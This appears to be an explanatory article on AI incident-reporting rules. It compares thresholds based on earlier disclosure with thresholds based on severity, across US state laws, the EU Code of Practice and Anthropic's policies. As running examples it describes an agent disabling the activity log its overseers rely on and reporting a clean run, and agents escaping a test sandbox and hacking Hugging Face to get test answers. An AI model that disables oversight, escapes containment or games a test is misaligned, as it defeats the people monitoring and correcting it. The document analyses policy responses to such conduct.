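# Disclosure-relative reporting thresholds and what AI developers choose to reveal

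## What a disclosure-relative reporting threshold is, and where AI rules use one

A disclosure-relative reporting threshold requires a company to report a behavior of its product only if no earlier disclosure covers it. In AI, the company is the developer of a large general-purpose model, and the behavior might be the model deceiving its users or working around a security control. The usual alternative is a *severity threshold*, which requires the developer to report any behavior that is serious enough, regardless of earlier disclosures.

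The choice of threshold matters because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does and already publish a great deal. A rule that exempts published behavior spares an agency from reading the same thing twice. It also gives developers a reason to publish broad descriptions early, so that later behavior counts as already known. People who work on AI policy disagree about which effect is larger, and some think the main danger is any rule that leaves a developer worse off for having looked for problems. AI reporting rules are too new to settle this, so most of the evidence comes from securities law, drug safety and software security, which have used similar rules for much longer.

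### How the rule works

Let s(b) stand for how serious a behavior b is, and L for the level of seriousness at which the rule-maker wants a report. A severity threshold is then very short:

report b if s(b) ≥ L.

A disclosure-relative threshold adds a condition:

report b if s(b) ≥ L and b is not in C(D).

D is everything the developer has disclosed so far, and C(D) is the set of behaviors those disclosures cover. A behavior in C(D) is a *listed behavior*, and the developer does not have to report it.

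Most of the difficulty is in determining C. Anyone with access can read the documents in D, but somebody has to judge whether a sentence from March describes an event in June. Adding a sentence to D can enlarge C(D) but never shrink it, so under the pure form of the rule, further disclosure can remove duties but never create them. How many duties a sentence removes depends on how broad it is, which has little to do with how much a reader learns from it. A warning that a model "may behave in unintended ways" covers nearly everything and is close to useless. Wording like that, which would fit almost any product, is *boilerplate*. *Notice-dumping* is disclosing many risks, or very vague ones, so that later events count as already disclosed.

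A duty to report material changes also involves a comparison with an earlier document, but it applies a different test. The developer must report when the model, its safeguards or its uses have changed enough since the last document, regardless of what it has listed over the years. If a listed behavior becomes a hundred times more common, for example, that is plainly a material change even though the behavior was already listed. The duty is ambiguous about the baseline, which could be the model as it really was on the earlier date or the model as the document described it. The difference matters when staff discover a behavior that the model had all along, because the description was wrong but the model has not changed.

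In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) sometimes switches off the activity log that its developer's staff use to check what it did. When the developer released the model, it published a system card, a document describing the model's tests and observed behavior. The only statement in the card that bears on the log is that the model "may take unexpected actions".

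| What happens | Severity threshold | Disclosure-relative threshold | Duty to report material changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff discover the behavior a month after release | Report, if losing the log is serious enough | Report only if "may take unexpected actions" does not cover it | Report if the baseline is the card's description; probably no report if the baseline is the model itself |
| The agent does it again, after the developer has described it precisely | Report again, if serious enough | No report | No report |
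| The share of tasks with a missing log rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Report, if serious enough | No report, unless the earlier disclosure covered only the lower rate | Report |

The developer's lawyer would argue that the card warned of unexpected actions and that switching off a log is one. An official would reply that nobody could have guessed this from reading the card. The rule alone does not settle which of them is right. A severity threshold would shift the argument from the card's wording to the event and its possible consequences. The two sides could still disagree, because "serious enough" is also a judgment and a missing log has not in itself hurt anyone.

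### Who receives which document

Whether information counts as "disclosed" depends partly on who can read it. A *system card* is a public document that the developer posts with the model. It describes the tests the developer ran, the model's abilities and limits, and what testers saw the model do.

A *risk report* periodically assesses the overall risk from a developer's models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits to producing one every three to six months in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The public receives a redacted version, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Outside reviewers must receive it if the trust asks for a review, or if the report covers models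 above a certain level of capability and the redactions are significant.

Incident reports go to government, and California, New York and Illinois all exempt them from public-records requests. The public will get an anonymized, aggregated annual summary from each state agency, beginning in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The same three laws require large developers to send the agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of models, by default every three months. These summaries are also confidential.

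A developer can disclose a behavior only to an emergency-management office, or publicly in one line of a very long card. A rule that exempts disclosed behavior has to specify which kind of disclosure counts. In the example, an agency that had already received a precise confidential description of the log problem would gain little from a second one, but customers running the agent would still know only that it "may take unexpected actions".

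### What counts as an incident under the state laws

Three American states have enacted reporting laws for the most powerful AI models. Congress has bills before it but has enacted none. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) treats the three state laws together as, in effect, a national framework. The laws apply to *frontier* models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place extra duties on *large* frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

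As of December 2026, only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. Illinois came last, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most of its provisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor a year later.

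All three laws require developers to report a *critical safety incident*, and they define it by the same four triggers. The wording matches almost exactly across the Illinois act, New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the bill analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025):

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
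- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

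Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the states' definitions of "catastrophic risk" virtually identical. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

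The deadlines differ more than the definitions. The corresponding duty in the European Union covers "serious incidents", and most leading developers have agreed to meet it by following a Code of Practice.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
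| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reporting starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code; the AI Office has had power to enforce the underlying duties since August 2, 2026 | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

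In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer then reports to whichever authority fits the danger, which may be the police. The states also differ on when the deadline starts to run. In the California text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), it can start once the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a New York developer has less time to investigate before reporting.

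No earlier disclosure affects any of the triggers. If an event met the definition, a developer that had fully described the log problem in its system card, with rates and transcripts, would still have to report the event to California within 15 days, just as it would if it had published nothing. The laws do contain one exclusion for public information. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information in the model's output that people can find in much the same form outside any such model, such as in a chemistry textbook. This exclusion does not depend on what a developer has admitted about the model. If anything, the word "foreseeable" in the definition is a reason not to exempt listed behavior, since a developer that lists a hazard has shown that it foresaw it.

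The laws do exempt behavior in certain tests, but Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff written for the evaluation group METR, that this *evaluation exemption* applies only to the deception trigger. If testers build a scenario that tempts the agent to switch off its log, and it does so, the developer has nothing to report. An ordinary programming test is also an evaluation, but nobody designed it "to elicit this behavior", so if the agent switches off its log there, the exemption, read literally, seems not to apply.

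An agent that switches off a log subverts monitoring, but the developer often would not have to report it. The act must also be deceptive, and an agent that says in its summary that it disabled logging to save disk space has hidden nothing. The monitoring must be the developer's own, so a customer's log may not count. The episode must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to show for a coding assistant but easier for an agent that has wide access to the developer's own research systems, conceals the gap in the log and reports a clean run. The other triggers all require actual harm, in two cases death or bodily injury. The California committee's analysis lists an amendment limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

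So the state laws set a high severity threshold. Plenty of behavior that a safety researcher would want to know about falls below it, and developers must disclose that behavior only through the documents they publish or update.

### Where an earlier disclosure does count

Earlier documents matter in the rules about *when* a developer must publish or revise something. They also matter in proposals that developers report information because it is unexpected, but no state has adopted these proposals.

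The state laws require a transparency report before or at the time a developer deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A system card that contains the required information meets this requirement. The trigger is a change from one version of the model to another, so new knowledge alone does not require a new report. For example, if staff discover the log problem three weeks after release and leave the model alone, no new report is due. A large developer largely decides for itself which modifications are substantial, because the framework it must publish has to explain how it makes that decision.

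The required contents are also modest. Every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. Neither list specifically includes observed behavior. The laws do forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a warning that a model "may take unexpected actions" is true, and a prosecutor would have a hard time showing that it is misleading.

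Illinois has one duty that explicitly depends on whether facts have changed since an earlier filing. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state listing the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, and must renew it whenever that information changes materially.

### The European model report

The EU's version is more demanding. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the Code of Practice is one way to meet them. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies by other adequate means. The duties have applied since August 2025 to models put on the market from then on. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms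 that the AI Office, the Commission body in charge, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. A recent package of amendments postponed other parts of the act but did not change that date.

Signatories report serious incidents based on the type of harm, even if they had warned of that harm. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Earlier disclosure matters for a different obligation, which is to keep a Model Report up to date. The Model Report is similar to a system card but confidential. The developer gives it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them, and it must contain a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable.

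Measure 7.6 of the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or use, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and new evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the update follows from a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete it before the changed model goes on sale. For other updates, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time", and then five business days to give the AI Office access.

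In the log example, this duty depends on the developer's earlier written argument for safety rather than its list of known behaviors. If the developer had argued that loss of control was an acceptable risk because staff review the activity log and would spot sabotage, the discovery that the agent can switch the log off would undermine a main part of that argument. An update would then be due whatever the system card contained. If the developer had instead argued that the agent was too weak to do serious damage, the justification might still hold after the same discovery.

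The Code also requires developers to set out in the Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and its first example of grounds for updating the report is that one of these conditions has occurred. A developer that had listed "the agent disables its own log" would have to update its report if the agent did so, whereas under a disclosure-relative threshold the same sentence would have excused the developer from reporting it. Developers can respond by listing few or vague conditions, but the other grounds for an update apply regardless.

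The Code also requires a developer to send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions if the developer will market a more capable model within a month, if the model meets the Code's test of being similarly safe or safer than a reference model, or if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) "have not changed" since the last report. The last exception revives the ambiguity about baselines, because a rule about changes in the model can give a different result from a rule about changes in what the developer knows. If a developer discovers that an agent has been disabling its log from the start, the agent has not changed, even though the developer now understands it differently. The developer could not rely on the exception for long, since it would still have a separate duty to repair the undermined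 justification.

### Anthropic's policy and its proposal to governments

The clearest disclosure-relative test in AI is in a company's voluntary policy. It has a forerunner in a promise that Anthropic made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5: it would write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly exceeding that model's capabilities. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The baseline there was a single named model. The Responsible Scaling Policy now has a moving one, in a clause on "off-cycle updates" that the company refined in May. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of an individual model's risks, outside the regular schedule, in two situations:

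- It publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed in the areas of chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (roughly, sabotage by the AI system itself) or automated research.
- It determines that a model in *internal* use could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model whose risks in these areas it has publicly analyzed. It then has 30 days.

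The earlier analysis can be in "a prior Risk Report, System Card, or other public artifact". In the notation above, D is the set of models with a public analysis, and the clause applies to a new model only if its capability, or its risk if the model is internal, is significantly beyond that of the models already in D. Each entry in D therefore represents a whole model's level of risk, not a single behavior. Anthropic makes the comparison itself.

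For the log, this means that discovering the behavior would not trigger an off-cycle analysis unless it led Anthropic to conclude that an internal model was significantly riskier than anything it had analyzed. The finding would wait for the next regular risk report, which must set out the evidence about the behavior of each model it covers, with no exemption for things already listed. A risk report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after that. A behavior that staff discover the day after a coverage date could therefore go about seven months without a required public account, unless a new model's system card described it sooner or the company chose to include late information, as the policy allows.

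In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed rules for AI developers generally in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of nonbinding recommendations addressed mainly to the US federal government. Its tests differ from those in the company's own policy, and none depends on what a developer has previously disclosed. A developer would publish a system card when it deploys a model for general access that, in some category of catastrophic risk, is "materially more capable than any covered model it has previously deployed", or that has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months, discussing "material changes in capabilities since the prior report", and report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 15 days. The framework defines those incidents as the state laws do, including the evaluation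 exemption, except that the theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt.

The June proposal's system-card test compares a new model with the best one already deployed, while the Responsible Scaling Policy compares it with models that have a public analysis. Over several releases, the two can give different results. Suppose a developer scores its models on an index of dangerous capability, where ten points is a material or significant difference, and releases models scoring 100, 108, 116 and 124 with the same safeguards. It has published a full analysis of only the first. Under the proposal, none of the later models requires a system card because each is only eight points above the previous one, though the last is 24 points above the only model with a public analysis. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the third model would require an analysis because it is 16 points above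 the first. In practice, Anthropic's policy assumes a system card with every new model, so a less forthcoming developer would be likelier to use the loophole in the proposal's test. The proposal's six-monthly risk report would catch such a developer, because its baseline is the previous report and small steps add up.

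## The case for reporting only what is new

An incident report is useful to officials if it leads them to act differently, such as by warning other companies, opening an investigation or changing a rule. A report of something they already knew rarely does that, and reading it takes time away from other reports. For these reasons, people who favor exempting disclosed behavior value a report by how much it changes the reader's beliefs.

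The value of a report on behavior b is how much better an agency can act knowing both b and the earlier disclosures D than knowing D alone. If b adds nothing to D, the report has no value, however serious b may be. Suppose the agent from the previous section, which sometimes switches off its activity log, completes a million tasks a day and does this in 1 of every 10,000. A duty to report each episode would produce 100 reports a day. The first would alarm an agency that had never heard of the problem. But if the developer had already published the behavior, its rate and its cause, the agency would learn almost nothing from the hundredth.

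Agencies have little attention to spare. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic. They reviewed studies of reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety, and recommend that a reporting system for AI start with a narrow list of severe events, because broad criteria dilute the reports and overwhelm the people who read them. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts events partly by whether anyone has observed or documented them before.

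### Reporting what would change the understanding of risk

Writing for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Their case is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, 2026, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test.

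The state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception trigger could apply, and it is unclear whether the episode met it. Arnold and Llerena object that an agency often needs the report to judge whether there was deception or a greater risk to the public.

They would tie reporting to the information most likely to change how the government or the public understands risk. Their candidates are information that is unexpected, that points to advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveals a failure of safety or security. They add that some types of event may matter less once people have "thoroughly understood and accounted for" how those events happen. An agency with rulemaking power could then adjust the list.

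This shares a premise with a disclosure-relative threshold but has a different rule. An escape that everyone had predicted could still be reportable as a security failure. The agency would decide when a type of event had become familiar, whereas under a disclosure-relative threshold the developer can make it familiar by publishing a sentence. Arnold and Llerena also want much more reporting than the state laws require and propose no exemption for disclosed behavior.

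Supporters of an exemption can still build on that argument, because "unexpected" needs a baseline. If the baseline is what the developer privately expected, the best-informed developer reports least and outsiders cannot check its claim. If it is what the agency expected, the developer has to guess what that was. If it is what has been published, the developer and the agency can both read it, and an auditor could at least test whether a behavior was new.

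The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that overly broad definitions could generate so many reports that officials miss the ones they could act on, and that vague definitions would lead each company to report different things. The forum is an industry group whose members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have an obvious interest in a narrow duty, and the brief offers no figures. But researchers without that interest describe the same tension. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries and conclude that a threshold should ideally capture new hazards without being so low that reports overwhelm the system.

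The forum wants precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, with near misses and other early warnings left to voluntary channels. It says companies will share less through those channels if sharing can trigger a reporting duty. But the brief does not propose excusing a company from reporting a qualifying incident because it had described the behavior earlier.

### The crying-wolf model

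Economics has a formal account of how too much reporting can destroy information. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled the reports that banks send to the authorities about possible money laundering. The model runs in five steps:

1. A transfer is either legitimate or laundering.
2. The bank can pay to check it. The check yields a clue that is right more often than not but never certain.
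3. The bank decides whether to report the transfer, which also costs money. The report is a bare flag, because the bank cannot fit everything it knows into a short form.
4. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

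The bank also cannot prove afterwards what the clue looked like, so "it seemed innocent at the time" is no defense. Let q be the chance that an innocent-looking transfer is laundering anyway, i the chance that the government proves laundering when the bank has not reported it, F the fine, and r the cost of a report. The bank will report even innocent-looking transfers once

q × i × F > r.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 100 of which are laundering, and its clue about each transfer is right 90% of the time. The clue is suspicious for 180 transfers, of which 90 are laundering, and innocent-looking for 820, of which 10 are laundering. Suppose also that if the bank reports only the 180, the government uncovers the truth for 82% of the reported transfers and 2% of the rest. Checking a transfer costs the bank $18, and reporting it costs $100. For an innocent-looking transfer, q is 1 in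 82 and i is 2%, so the expected fine for not reporting it is F divided by 4,100. Once F passes $410,000, that expected fine exceeds the $100 cost of a report, and the bank reports all 1,000 transfers.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Share of reports that concern laundering | Laundering cases proved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Skips the checks and reports nothing | No reports | 16 |
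| $20,000 to $410,000 | Checks, and reports only suspicious transfers | 50% | 74 |
| Above $410,000 | Checks, and reports everything | 10% | 16 |

The model has no stable outcome for fines between the very low ones and $20,000. The top and bottom rows show that when the bank reports everything, it spends money on checks and paperwork, but the government has no better idea where to look than when the bank reports nothing. Takáts suggests lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period in which banks with good reporting records face no fines.

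He also compared the model with American data. Fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. The agency that receives the reports complained of "defensive filing", in which banks report transactions regardless of how suspicious they are. All this fits the model, but a few national totals cannot rule out other explanations, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after September 2001.

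More pressure to report does not always bury the good reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) estimates from data on individual Italian banks that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. The model allows for this, since pressure on a negligent bank can move it from the top row of the table to the middle one. Pressure buries the good reports only past a certain point, and nobody knows where that point lies for AI.

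Parts of the model apply to AI developers. Where the law punishes only missed reports, an unsure developer will report to be safe. Reports under the state laws also contain almost as little information as the bank's flag, since according to Arnold and Llerena the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. But developers can keep transcripts that show what they knew, and only a few companies are large enough to face the full set of duties. Because the triggers are also high, a flood of reports seems unlikely under the current laws.

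A flood of reports is more plausible under the broader duties that Arnold and Llerena want. But they also suggest periodic reporting and letting companies aggregate their reports, which would reduce the burden without exempting anything. In the log example, an official could read "100 episodes today, same cause as before" in a few seconds. That weakens the argument from scarce attention, at least for behavior that repeats with little change.

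### The flood of reports from drug trials

Drug regulators have been flooded with reports even under a rule that exempts known events. A company testing a drug must quickly notify the FDA and the trial's investigators of an adverse event if it is serious, unexpected (roughly, not already listed in the drug's reference document) and suspected to be caused by the drug. Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, counted an average of 17,686 such reports a year between 2006 and 2014 at the FDA's cancer and blood-disease office alone. The FDA had tightened its definitions in 2010 to cut useless reports, but the number of reports per drug application rose slightly afterwards.

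The team, which included FDA officials, then audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015. Only 38 met all three criteria, according to a passage quoted by Mezher (2016) in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*. Of those, 16 described events that doctors would expect in the patients under study, which left 22 informative reports, or 14% of the sample.

Between about 75 and 86 of the 160 reports concerned events that the drug's documents already listed. The number is uncertain because Mezher's article gives 54% as a share of all the reports, while Meredith Chuk, a co-author, later gave it as a share of the uninformative ones. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017) quotes Chuk as saying that, as a result, valid safety signals had become "much more difficult to detect".

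The audit is good evidence that officials can receive far more reports than they have a use for. It is weaker evidence that reports of known events are worthless, because it classed reports of listed events as uninformative by definition. Nobody tested whether a reader could have learned from those reports, for example, that a listed reaction was becoming more common.

It also shows the limits of an exemption, because the companies reported listed events in large numbers even though they did not have to. Jarow and colleagues attribute the over-reporting to fear of liability, differences between countries' rules and unclear thresholds. An AI developer could easily reason the same way. If its lawyers are unsure whether "may take unexpected actions" covers a missing log, the cautious choice is to report it, and the agency then has just as much to read as it would without the exemption. Chuk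 said that companies that had invested in complying with the 2010 rule saw a drastic fall in the number of reports they sent. But the problem persisted. The FDA (2025) issued new final guidance on December 15, 2025, and RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025) says the guidance aims to reduce over-reporting of events that reflect no real change in risk.

### Rewarding early candor

Another argument for the exemption concerns what developers disclose before anything goes wrong. Arnold and Llerena observe that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A developer that publicly discloses an embarrassing behavior therefore draws scrutiny that a silent competitor avoids.

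An exemption pays some of that cost back. Suppose a developer expects n later episodes of a behavior, each of which would cost r to report, and expects the extra scrutiny from disclosing the behavior now to cost s. Without an exemption, disclosure costs s and saves nothing. With one, disclosure pays whenever

n × r > s.

The public can gain from this too. If the developer describes the log problem in the system card, customers can set up their own logs before they run the agent, and other developers can test their models for the same fault. Incident reports would come later and go only to an agency that keeps them confidential.

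Gailmard and colleagues stress that companies must see some value in complying, and the idea fits that principle. Their suggestions include access to pooled industry data and a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for companies that report promptly and openly. A disclosure-relative threshold differs from that safe harbor because it removes the need to report instead of protecting companies that have reported.

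The reward for disclosure also doesn't match what the public most needs to know. It grows with the number of reports avoided, so it is largest for frequent behavior and close to nothing for a rare failure that could be catastrophic. If a vague sentence counts as a disclosure, it brings the developer at least as large a reward as a precise one and attracts less scrutiny.

### What the position has to assume

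These arguments all assume that a disclosure informs its readers as well as the report it replaces. A precise disclosure may come close. If the card gives the rate of missing logs, the conditions that produce them and the safeguards in place, a report of one more missing log adds little. But the disclosure describes the past, so an agency that receives no reports of listed behavior would miss a later rise in the rate. Similarly, in Takáts's model, a government that receives no reports is as badly informed as one that receives a report on everything.

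A vague disclosure fails at once, and Takáts gives a reason to expect vague disclosures. He applies his model to product warnings and company filings as well as to banks. A firm may lose a lawsuit if it omits a warning but pays almost nothing to add a pointless one, so warnings pile up and customers agree to terms they have not read. The average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000, which he thinks may be a sign of crying wolf. If developers respond similarly to an exemption, the excess information will move from incident reports to system cards, and officials will have as much to read as before.

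American data-breach laws show how an exemption based on this kind of assumption can fail. Some states excused companies from reporting a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, on the assumption that the thief could not read it. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that companies also did not report breaches in which the thief had taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

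## The case for reporting serious behavior whether or not it was disclosed

People who favor a severity threshold expect an exemption for disclosed AI behavior to fail much as the exemption for encrypted data did. A disclosure describes a behavior as it was when the developer wrote about it, and the next episode may be worse. Officials may have to act on that episode even if it teaches them no general lesson.

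### How a known hazard can get worse

Suppose one developer's agents break out of their test environment about once every five years on average, and the developer has accurately disclosed this rate. A new model then raises the rate to twice a year. If episodes occur independently, the chance of exactly two in a year is 27% at the new rate and 1.6% at the old one. An agency that received two reports in a year would have good reason to think something had changed. If disclosed behavior is exempt from reporting, the agency receives neither report and continues to believe the old rate.

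A duty to report material changes would, in principle, cover such a trend. But the developer would first have to decide that two episodes were a trend rather than bad luck, and it has a strong incentive to delay that decision. Under a severity threshold, the agency receives reports of the episodes and can judge for itself.

A behavior can also become more dangerous without becoming more common. An agent that switches off its activity log while tidying a customer's spreadsheets is a nuisance. If the developer later gives the same agent access to the systems used to train new models, switching off the log could conceal sabotage. The same sentence in a system card would accurately describe the behavior in both situations.

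Some patterns are visible only across companies. Three developers might each disclose that their agents sometimes get around network restrictions. If agents at all three then escaped in the same month through the same flaw in a widely used piece of testing software, a disclosure-relative threshold would not require any of the developers to report it, and each would know only about its own episode. An agency with all three reports could warn everyone else who uses the software. Being able to warn other users is also a reason to require software companies to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

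In each of these examples, a report would add a lot to the earlier disclosure because the number of episodes, the setting or the cause would be new information, even though the type of behavior was already known.

### The list a developer would write

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong a reason an exemption gives developers to write a long list.

A serious behavior happens once every five years on average. Covering it with a vague sentence costs $1,000 a year, mostly for a lawyer's time. A specific entry costs $30,000 a year, because staff must measure the behavior, describe the conditions that produce it and answer customers' questions. Reporting an episode costs either $200,000 or $100,000, including any inquiry that follows. A developer that lists nothing can therefore expect to spend either $40,000 or $20,000 a year on reports. It chooses the cheapest option.

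| Rule | If a report costs 200 | If a report costs 100 | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listing exempts, even a vague one | Developer lists vaguely, for 1 | Developer lists vaguely, for 1 | Nothing |
| Only a specific listing exempts | Developer lists specifically, for 30 | Developer reports episodes, for 20 | A precise description if a report costs 200, or each episode if it costs 100 |
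| No listing exempts (a severity threshold) | Developer reports episodes, for 40 | Developer reports episodes, for 20 | Each episode |

In general, if a behavior happens λ times a year, a report costs r and an entry that earns the exemption costs c, listing pays when

λ × r > c.

If a report costs 200 and a vague entry costs 1, the developer saves money by listing any behavior it expects to happen more than once in 200 years. Even an honest developer can end up with hundreds of entries, most of which will never matter. If only specific entries count, listing saves money only for behavior the developer expects more than about once in seven years, and it reports anything rarer when it happens.

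On these numbers, the case against exempting disclosed behavior is strong when the disclosure is vague and much weaker when it is precise. When a report costs 200, exempting specific listings gives the agency a description in advance and costs the developer 10 less than a severity threshold would. The severity threshold alone gives the agency nothing until an episode occurs, and at 0.2 episodes a year, there is an 82% chance that a given year has none. A separate duty to publish test results can provide some early warning. Without such a duty, the severity threshold is preferable only if later changes matter more than early warning, or if officials cannot reliably tell a specific listing from a vague one.

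### What the calculation assumes

In the table, officials always recognize a vague listing. If they instead mistake one for a specific listing with probability a, and a report costs 200, the developer can expect to pay 1 + (1 − a) × 40 for listing vaguely. This is less than the 30 for a specific listing once a exceeds 27.5%. When a report costs 100, a vague listing has an expected cost of 1 + (1 − a) × 20, which is less than the cost of plain reporting once a exceeds 5%. The developer would still have to report whenever officials rejected the listing, but the agency would spend its time arguing about wording. A severity threshold avoids these arguments because nobody has to judge the listing.

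The rule also works only if the developer obeys it. If the agency has a chance p of discovering an unreported episode and would then impose a fine F, a developer that cares only about money reports only when p × F exceeds the cost of reporting. Suppose a report costs 200 and the expected fine for hiding an episode is 100. Hiding then costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 a year, which is cheaper than a specific listing, so the developer neither lists nor reports. A severity threshold is just as vulnerable, since the developer would hide the episode under that rule too.

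Another assumption is that the developer knows about the behavior and roughly how often to expect it. A developer can't write a specific entry for behavior it hasn't found, although a vague sentence can cover that behavior by accident, so an exemption for vague listings is worse than the table suggests. But a severity threshold gives the developer a reason not to look for serious episodes, because each one it finds is a potential expense.

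An agency might learn a good deal even under a rule that rewards vague listings, because developers also publish findings to inform customers and researchers and to help their own reputations. "Nothing" in the table refers only to what the reporting rule adds.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills in Congress would set severity thresholds well below those of the state laws, and neither makes an exception for behavior that a developer has already disclosed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws, but does not require death or bodily injury for two of them: unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model.

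A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that it has occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are close to those in New York and Illinois. The duty applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, whatever its revenue. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

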